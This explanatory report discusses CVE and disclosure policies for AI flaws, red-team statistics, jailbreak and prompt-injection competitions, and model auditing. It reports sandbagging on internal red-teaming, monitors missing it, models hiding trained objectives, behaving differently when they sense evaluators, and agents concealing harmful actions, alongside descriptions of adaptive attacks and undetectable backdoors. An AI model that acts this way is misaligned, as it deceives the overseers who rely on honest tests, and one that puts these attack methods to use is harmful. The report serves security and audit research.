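NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes giving a model a CVE number only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and if the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, thinks models almost never meet either condition. The main exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden behaviour, because people can identify the tampered file and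 stop using it.

EchoLeak is consistent with NVIDIA's position because its CVE number was assigned to Copilot, not to the model inside it. The scam-message jailbreak fails the second test because it works on many models. It is more debatable whether it also fails the first. NVIDIA regards a jailbroken model as working normally, since it is applying its weights as trained. By that standard hardly any output could count as a failure, even though developers train their models specifically to refuse such requests. NVIDIA would rather blame the surrounding application for not detecting the hostile request, but rewording the request can fool an application's filter too.

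The CVE Program takes a less sweeping position in its current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026. When assigners decide whether to give a vulnerability a number, they must not base the decision solely on the product's use of AI. The rules also recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix exists, so David C's pessimism about fixing prompt injections is not a reason to leave them out of the catalogue.

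Other rules are more likely to exclude the jailbreak. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Nor should the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or implemented incorrectly. This second rule, which the programme reworded in 2026, doesn't mention AI, but a model's learned refusals seem to be this kind of mitigation.

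The programme's AI working group had already made a similar distinction for prompt injection. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, the group concluded early on that an injection that only evades detection should generally not get a CVE number, but one that exposes personal data can. The group was also drafting a playbook for companies that release AI products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

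Under the current rules, the scam-message jailbreak probably wouldn't get a number, mainly because it violates no recognised security property. It could still do harm, and its finder could report it through a broader system such as FLARE-AI.

### What AI companies accept

Most people who find a flaw deal with a company's disclosure policy before they deal with the CVE Program. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined these policies across 264 companies, a list the researchers made by merging the market analyst Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories. They searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the web for a way to report vulnerabilities. They found one at 168 companies (64%), although at 21 of these it was little more than an email address.

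Only 48 companies (18%) explicitly discussed AI vulnerabilities. The researchers found 140 references to particular types of AI flaw in these companies' policies and recorded whether each type was in scope, meaning the company would accept reports of it.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of a security goal, such as unauthorised access to data | 29 | 3 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
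| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies excluded issues related to AI features, such as harmful output and hallucination, more often than any other group of issues, in half of all references. They were much more willing to accept a flaw described by the security goal it violated. EchoLeak would be easier to submit than the scam-message jailbreak under most of these policies.

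Companies explained exclusions more often by a lack of security impact than by an inability to fix the problem. Eight said that excluded issues had no demonstrable security impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that the problem could not be reproduced, and only two that they couldn't patch it. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because each one affects only the user's own session, though it added that fully preventing them might be "completely infeasible".

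The numbers are small, and a company's written policy doesn't always match what it does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection even though its policy didn't mention AI. Policies were also changing quickly. More than fifteen companies revised their AI provisions in 2025, and the study's data end in August of that year.

Bug bounties were more developed than the policies might suggest. The researchers found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws, and four paid less. Anthropic had also extended its programme to universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals on many kinds of request. A company can evidently pay for such reports and use them to improve its defences without a catalogue entry for the flaw or any hope of fixing it completely.

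For many harms, though, there was hardly anywhere to send a report. The researchers compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving the companies that discussed AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The real share of incidents may be lower, because journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired leak. The study recommends that companies at least track these harms through separate safety channels and share the data with outside researchers, but does not go as far as recommending that they treat the harms as vulnerabilities.

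## What a red-team result shows

In the invented scam-message example, company C's chatbot complied with 9 of 50 reworded requests. Suppose C retrains the model and hires a red team, which tries 1,000 times to make the chatbot write a scam message and fails every time. C would like to tell its customers that the problem is solved. Whether the result supports that claim depends partly on how the red team worked, but even a well-run test in which every attack fails proves less than most people would expect.

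### How a red team tests a model

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a well-documented exercise that measured how hard it was to jailbreak the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

The testers first set the scope, which was whether a user could get help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They tested only chat, so the results don't cover agents with tools. Scope can determine the result. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had invested particularly in protecting against a few kinds of misuse.

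A red team also has to decide how much its attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may have the model's weights and see its internal calculations, may see the probability the model gives to each possible token, or may see only the finished text. FAR.AI's testers saw only the text, as an ordinary customer would.

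A red-team result also depends on the budget of time, money and attempts. FAR.AI's team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Trying every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests for each type of harm. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that type of harm.

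A red-team result also depends on how the answers are graded. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, too many for people to read, so it used automated graders and checked them against human judgement on 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks, but they missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% bar. The counts in the table are therefore probably too low.

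| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Timm and colleagues sent the companies the full report before publishing a version without details that might help attackers.

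About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. A success rate therefore depends on the attackers as well as the model.

A clean result can also mislead when the attacker is an AI model that isn't really trying, because its failures are then very weak evidence that the target is secure. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on internal red-teaming tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed this (Kovacs 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

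### What 1,000 failed attempts rule out

Suppose C's red team did try, and that every attempt had the same probability *p* of succeeding, regardless of how the others went. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, the team would see 1,000 failures in a row only about once in 23,000 such tests, so C can safely rule out a *p* of 1%.

By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would produce no successes in *n* attempts less than 5% of the time. The highest *p* left is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *n* is large, this value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 attempts, C can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of attempts of this kind would succeed.

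An attacker needs to succeed only once, and the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.3%, an attacker has a 3% chance with ten tries, 26% with 100 and 95% with 1,000. So a perfect score against 1,000 attempts is compatible with a 95% chance that an attacker gets through at least once in another 1,000.

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To be confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries had no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, C would need about 58,000 attempts without a success. C would need more if its graders missed as many jailbreaks as FAR.AI's did.

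The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's table comes from the same reasoning. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They assumed that such jailbreaks were as common as that result allowed, and calculated what an attacker using the same tools would spend to find one. The real cost could be much higher, though an attacker with a better method might pay much less.

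Real attempts are rarely independent, and this sometimes helps the defender. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's tests, for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported from it that when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, attackers would have had a 99% chance of getting through within 24 tries. Instead, they had got through 78.6% of the time by the 200th try, or 57.1% of the time by the same point with safeguards on. The model was probably easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others, so extra tries helped less than they would have if attempts were independent.

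In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. By the 3/*n* rule, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%.

### Attackers who adapt

A more serious problem with the formula is that *p* depends on who chooses the inputs. If C wanted to know how often its chatbot gave parents the wrong dose of painkiller, it could test a random sample of parents' questions. Next month's questions would probably be much like this month's, so the result would be a reasonable guide. Scammers' inputs aren't a random sample, because scammers keep the wordings that work, drop the rest, and may know what defence they face. If C's red team took its 1,000 attempts from a list of old jailbreaks, the result shows mainly that the model resists those jailbreaks.

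An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

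The defences used different methods. Some add text to remind the model of its real task. Against a standard set of fixed attacks, two of these let through as few as 1%, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Others train the model on examples of known attacks. The attack success rate against one of these rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Still others use a separate model to filter out suspicious text. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three such filters and 71% of the time against a fourth.

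The last group of defences relies on a secret. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a different task, which the attacker isn't supposed to know about, and compares what the model does in the two runs. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about this and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the method secret made some difference, but most attacks succeeded even when it was secret.

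Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better at attacking than the program. The collective result is still relevant to popular chatbots, which have to withstand attacks from many people.

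These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed against commercial products. The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether they could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. A defence that makes an attacker spend a week instead of a minute is worth having, but a success rate measured with almost unlimited computing power doesn't show that benefit. The researchers also tested most of the defences separately, whereas companies usually combine several. Combining filters didn't stop the attacks the researchers tried, but they still recommend filters as a limited protection because filters block less skilled attackers.

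### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, has had much larger groups attack models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025. AISI and several AI companies were among the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, where they had rules to follow and mock tools to use. An automated judge ruled on each entry, and participants could appeal to human experts.

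The participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions. Either figure is fair if the reader knows what it measures. Every model failed on every type of bad behaviour the organisers targeted. Attacks hidden in material the agent read had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

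Zou and colleagues then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours.

A later contest on the same platform had 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared directly with those of 2025, because this contest was harder to win. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it.

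The 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 is an average, and the chance of success varied widely between attempts. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 39% of the time. But nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios counted. Attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time when the organisers repeated them. So somebody who has found a working attack, or been given one, has a much better chance than 1 in 200. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

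For all 13 models, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The participants showed little sign of running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against using their success rates to measure security in real use. They showed participants the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for, which an outsider would rarely know. A few skilled participants also produced a disproportionate share of the results. But agents at a large company may read thousands of outside messages a day, so even a low success rate could matter.

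### How newer models fare

Models have become much harder to jailbreak, at least for the requests that developers worry about most. AISI found that jailbreaking one model for certain kinds of malicious request took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, though AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

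The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT, which is still not very long. That February, AISI had announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved too. In 2025, ten attempts were enough to beat most models on almost everything tested. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 system card, reports that the model failed on 0.1% of single attempts on the set of attacks that Zou and colleagues assembled, and that its failure rate stayed close to zero after 100 attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection test run by Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System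 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes.

Some of this improvement may be narrower than it looks, because a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers learn what is in it. Nasr and colleagues found this weakness in earlier tests of defences. Results against adaptive attacks are more informative. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a real gain, but it comes from the developer's own tests and covers only coding.

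FAR.AI's test did not include adaptive attacks, because searching for a new attack on each model would have cost too much. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this omission was important. It tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Disguising a request in a fixed way hardly worked any more, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes. FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 may well be accurate, but it doesn't cover the attacks most likely to work.

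The date of a red-team test can matter a lot, as with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. It returned on 1 July with that jailbreak addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreak. A customer who saw only the July result would not know about the June jailbreak and suspension.

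### Security theatre

Doubts about AI red-teaming are older than most of these results. In 2024, many companies and officials presented it as a main way to address the risks of AI, and a US presidential order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises from that period, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and early Claude models.

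Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises often had vague goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, and may have left the difficult ones untested. Only half of the exercises led to any published examples of what went wrong, and there was no standard for what to report. The researchers concluded that using red-teaming to quiet every concern about AI "verges on security theater", meaning that it would reassure people more than it protected them.

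Feffer and colleagues did not oppose red-teaming itself, and they proposed questions for anyone running an exercise to answer. These include which version of the model will be tested, what threat the team is considering, who is on the team, how much time and computing power they have, and what would count as success. FAR.AI and the organisers of the two competitions answer most of these questions, so the criticism applies much less to their work than to the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied. It still applies to a company that announces it has "red-teamed" a product without giving any details.

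Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams focus too much on models and too little on the systems and people around them, which better reporting wouldn't fix. They think a red team should start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. It should then follow the project through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired, and keep asking what people have done or left undone that could lead to a failure.

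At the furniture shop with the hijacked customer-service agent, a test of the model alone would show how often it follows hidden instructions. A test of the whole system might also reveal that the agent can look up any customer's order, that nobody reads the alerts at night, and that staff have stopped checking refunds before approving them. Approving refunds unchecked could lose the shop money even without an attack.

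By this standard, FAR.AI's exercise is narrow, since it tested models through a chat interface. The competitions came closer because the agents had tools and outside material to read, but the settings were simulated and had no staff or security team. Some companies test more broadly. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products, which aimed to imitate real attacks on complete systems.

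Majumdar and colleagues are right that a model's success rate is weak evidence about a product with different tools and staff. But their programme is so broad that it covers most of an organisation's risk management. A team that also has to question the business case, the data and the plan for retiring the system will have less time for attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that attacking well already takes a lot of effort. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems.

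### Finding failures or certifying their absence

Red-teamers reasonably reply to much of this criticism that their job is to find failures, not to certify that there are none. Feffer and colleagues cite an older security work that said red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one could make people share less about their vulnerabilities. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says of its own clean results, "That is not a certificate of safety." Nasr and colleagues argue that the most an evaluation can show is that people tried as hard as possible to break a defence and failed.

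Red teams are plainly useful for finding failures. AISI reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and that its findings led to concrete fixes. A successful attack is also much easier to interpret than a failed one. The 385 universal jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 show that its safeguards can be bypassed, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require the 3/*n* rule.

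Companies often use red-team results to decide whether to release a model, and customers use them to decide whether to buy it. For a customer, comparisons between models are probably the most reliable part of the results. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on each company's model, and when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their cost estimates, the dollar figures changed but the ranking did not.

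A red-team exercise that finds no serious flaw can support a carefully worded claim. Anthropic wrote of Opus 5.5 that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", which describes the outcome of its search and doesn't rule out such a jailbreak. The statement would be more informative to a reader who also knew how long the search lasted and how skilled the testers were. Even a long search can miss behaviour that a model shows only in conditions the testers never create.

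C could honestly tell its customers that a red team had failed in all 1,000 attempts, provided it also said who the attackers were, what they knew and whether they adapted their attacks, but it couldn't claim that the problem was solved.

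## What auditors need to see, and what they can miss

Company C chose the red team that failed in all 1,000 attempts, so a cautious customer may want someone else to check. C could hire an auditor, but they would first have to agree on what the auditor will examine.

The auditor could examine C's procedures. If C's policy requires an adaptive red-team test and a manager's signature before each release, the auditor checks the dates on the test reports and asks the manager what they read before signing. The auditor could also examine the system's security controls, such as whether an ordinary employee's account can copy the model's weights. Both jobs are much like the audit of sudo patches. A third option is to examine the model's behaviour, including how often it writes scam messages and whether it does anything harmful that nobody has thought to test for. This is harder, because there is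 no inventory of a model's behaviours for the auditor to sample.

C could follow all its procedures and still release a chatbot that helps scammers. It could also have a well-behaved model that any employee can steal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws conclusions about the whole. They want auditors of the most capable AI to cover a developer's systems, hardware and decision-making, including models that it uses only internally.

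### Records that make an audit possible

An auditor needs to know that the model on the test machine is the one customers use. C can show this with a hash, a short string calculated from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. If the hash of the tested weights matches the hash of the weights on C's servers, the two sets of weights are the same. C should also keep fixed versions of its filters and its standing instructions to the model, since changing either can change the chatbot's behaviour.

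Logs are useful only if nobody can edit them undetected. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate the hashes in all the later ones. An audited company that controls its own log could do this undetected unless it regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider who keeps it for comparison. Even then, the hashes can't show that the company logged everything.

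Training records matter because the finished model may not reveal a decision that shaped it. For example, an auditor who received only the released weights of Claude Mythos 5 wouldn't have known that Anthropic had trained another version on impossible tasks.

Auditors must also be able to repeat a test. Because a model's answers vary, this usually means saving the settings, running the test many times and comparing how often each result occurs. For an agent, it also means saving a copy of the files, tools and websites it had access to. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise important, along with access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

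Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's accurate conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or users' behaviour changes. They want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. An audit of C's chatbot would then expire when C retrained the model, though its findings about C's management might last longer.

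### Outputs, weights and people

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first full argument about how much AI auditors need to see. It distinguishes three kinds of access, which the table applies to C.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: the model's outputs only | Ask for scam messages in many ways and measure how often the chatbot complies | Failures on inputs that nobody thinks to try |
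| White-box: the weights and internal calculations | Search for failures mathematically; retrain a copy to bring out abilities that refusals conceal | Why C trained the model as it did, and how C's customers use it |
| Outside-the-box: documents, data, code and staff | Find out what C trained on, what its own tests showed and who overruled whom | Whatever C didn't write down and its staff don't mention |

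With white-box access, an auditor doesn't have to guess which prompts will produce a forbidden answer. A program can use the model's weights to calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the probability of that answer, and then make the changes that raise it. Companies worry that giving out weights makes theft more likely. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under contracts like those used in other industries.

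Some auditors put more value on talking to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer who is willing to help can point out the few documents that matter.

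### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even where those ratings were wrong. For example, the model learned from invented research documents that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it began adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

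Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included searching the data and studying the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This result supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but there were only four teams. The team that failed lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from this experiment which it needed more.

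In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on a larger scale. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, into a language model in four different ways, producing 56 models. They taught each model its behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations showing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

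The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
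| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing varied openings | No | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, varied in the same way | No | 53.2% |
| Forced first words of an answer, varied in the same way | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best tools that didn't. The agent was often the problem, so this result may not contradict Casper and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up accurate evidence and the agent would still underuse it, fail to pick it out from the noise or draw no conclusion from it. A skilled person might do better with the same tools. The agent also had no access to the training data, which three of the teams in the earlier experiment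 had. The best tools in the table don't need the weights, but they need more access than an ordinary chat window allows, so C would still have to grant special access.

The best tool's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. It found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool's advantage over plain chat was modest, and it largely disappeared when the stronger method had been used to train them not to confess. An auditor of a real model won't know which case it resembles, if either, because the behaviour may have arisen without anyone planting it.

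At a 58% success rate, an audit that finds nothing is useful but far from reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that C's model has a hidden behaviour, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. The auditor misses the behaviour 42% of the time, so an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability from 10% to 0.042 ÷ (0.042 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. The assumption about false alarms is generous, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent could guess ten times. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

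Models may also behave differently when they think an evaluator is present. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour according to who they believed was talking to them, even when the task was the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible".

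Chiodo proposes sampling the model's work when it doesn't expect to be watched. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of real conversations are enough, because they don't let an auditor anticipate new problems. Sampling and testing could partly make up for each other's gaps, since real conversations show how the model behaves with ordinary users and tests show what it might do in situations that haven't arisen yet.

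### Backdoors that no practical test can find

An auditor who has a model's weights and training data can still miss a well-hidden backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain models, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept.

Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few trivial details, such as the pence in each amount. It can do this with digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The firm builds the model to approve the loan if those details form a valid signature for the rest of the application, and otherwise to assess the application normally.

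An auditor who can only submit applications would have to guess a valid signature to find the backdoor. If the chance per application is 1 in 2^128, an auditor who had submitted a billion applications a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding it. The proof works for any kind of model and assumes only that nobody can feasibly forge digital signatures. Most of the internet's security depends on the same assumption.

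An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore constructed another backdoor, for some simple kinds of model whose training begins with random numbers. The dishonest firm picks numbers that look random but follow a secret pattern, and otherwise trains the model normally. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. So the auditor can read every weight and all the training data and still not know whether the backdoor is there.

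The result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The proof for auditors with full access covers simple models, not the large language models in chatbots. The person planting the backdoor must also control the training and have the skill to hide it, and auditors may well find cruder backdoors. Because the result concerns deliberate sabotage, it is little evidence of whether auditors can find behaviour that a model learned by accident.

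It also leaves other defences open. If the bank supplied the random numbers and could verify that the firm had used them, the firm couldn't hide a pattern in them. The bank could also make slight random changes to each application before the model processes it. This might spoil a signature without anyone having to find the backdoor, although too much change would make the model's ordinary decisions worse. The result is therefore a good reason to audit how a company trained its model as well as the finished model.

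### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had more access to AI companies' secrets than most outsiders. From August to October 2026, its staff tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing some of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

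METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's own index of test scores, was 1.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

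Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

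Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company does research faster is probably what its competitors would most like to read, and some safety advocates would not want them to have it either. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but the redactions prevent them from seeing it.

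The access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's August public risk report stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under a 2-times speedup and a statement that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

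METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions. Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misbehaving agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

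### How much assurance an audit gives

A customer who hears that an auditor has examined C needs to know how thorough the examination was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company as the levels rise. The auditor can rule out that the company is deceiving them about something important only at level 4.

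They regard level 1 as the best available when they wrote in January 2026, and recommend it for frontier AI in general. Companies closest to the state of the art should aim for level 2 soon, which involves a broader examination and more access to private information. Levels 3 and 4 aren't possible yet. Until they are, an auditor could honestly report finding nothing wrong in C's records, but not that C had disclosed everything.

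METR's work at Anthropic is hard to place on this scale. Its access seems deeper than level 1 requires, but it was answering one question about research speed and did not examine the company's security, products or treatment of users.

The proposal has 48 authors, including Stephen Casper and several people from METR, Transluce and other organisations that evaluate AI. They know the work, but some of their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. They do recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms.

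### The Accord and the state laws

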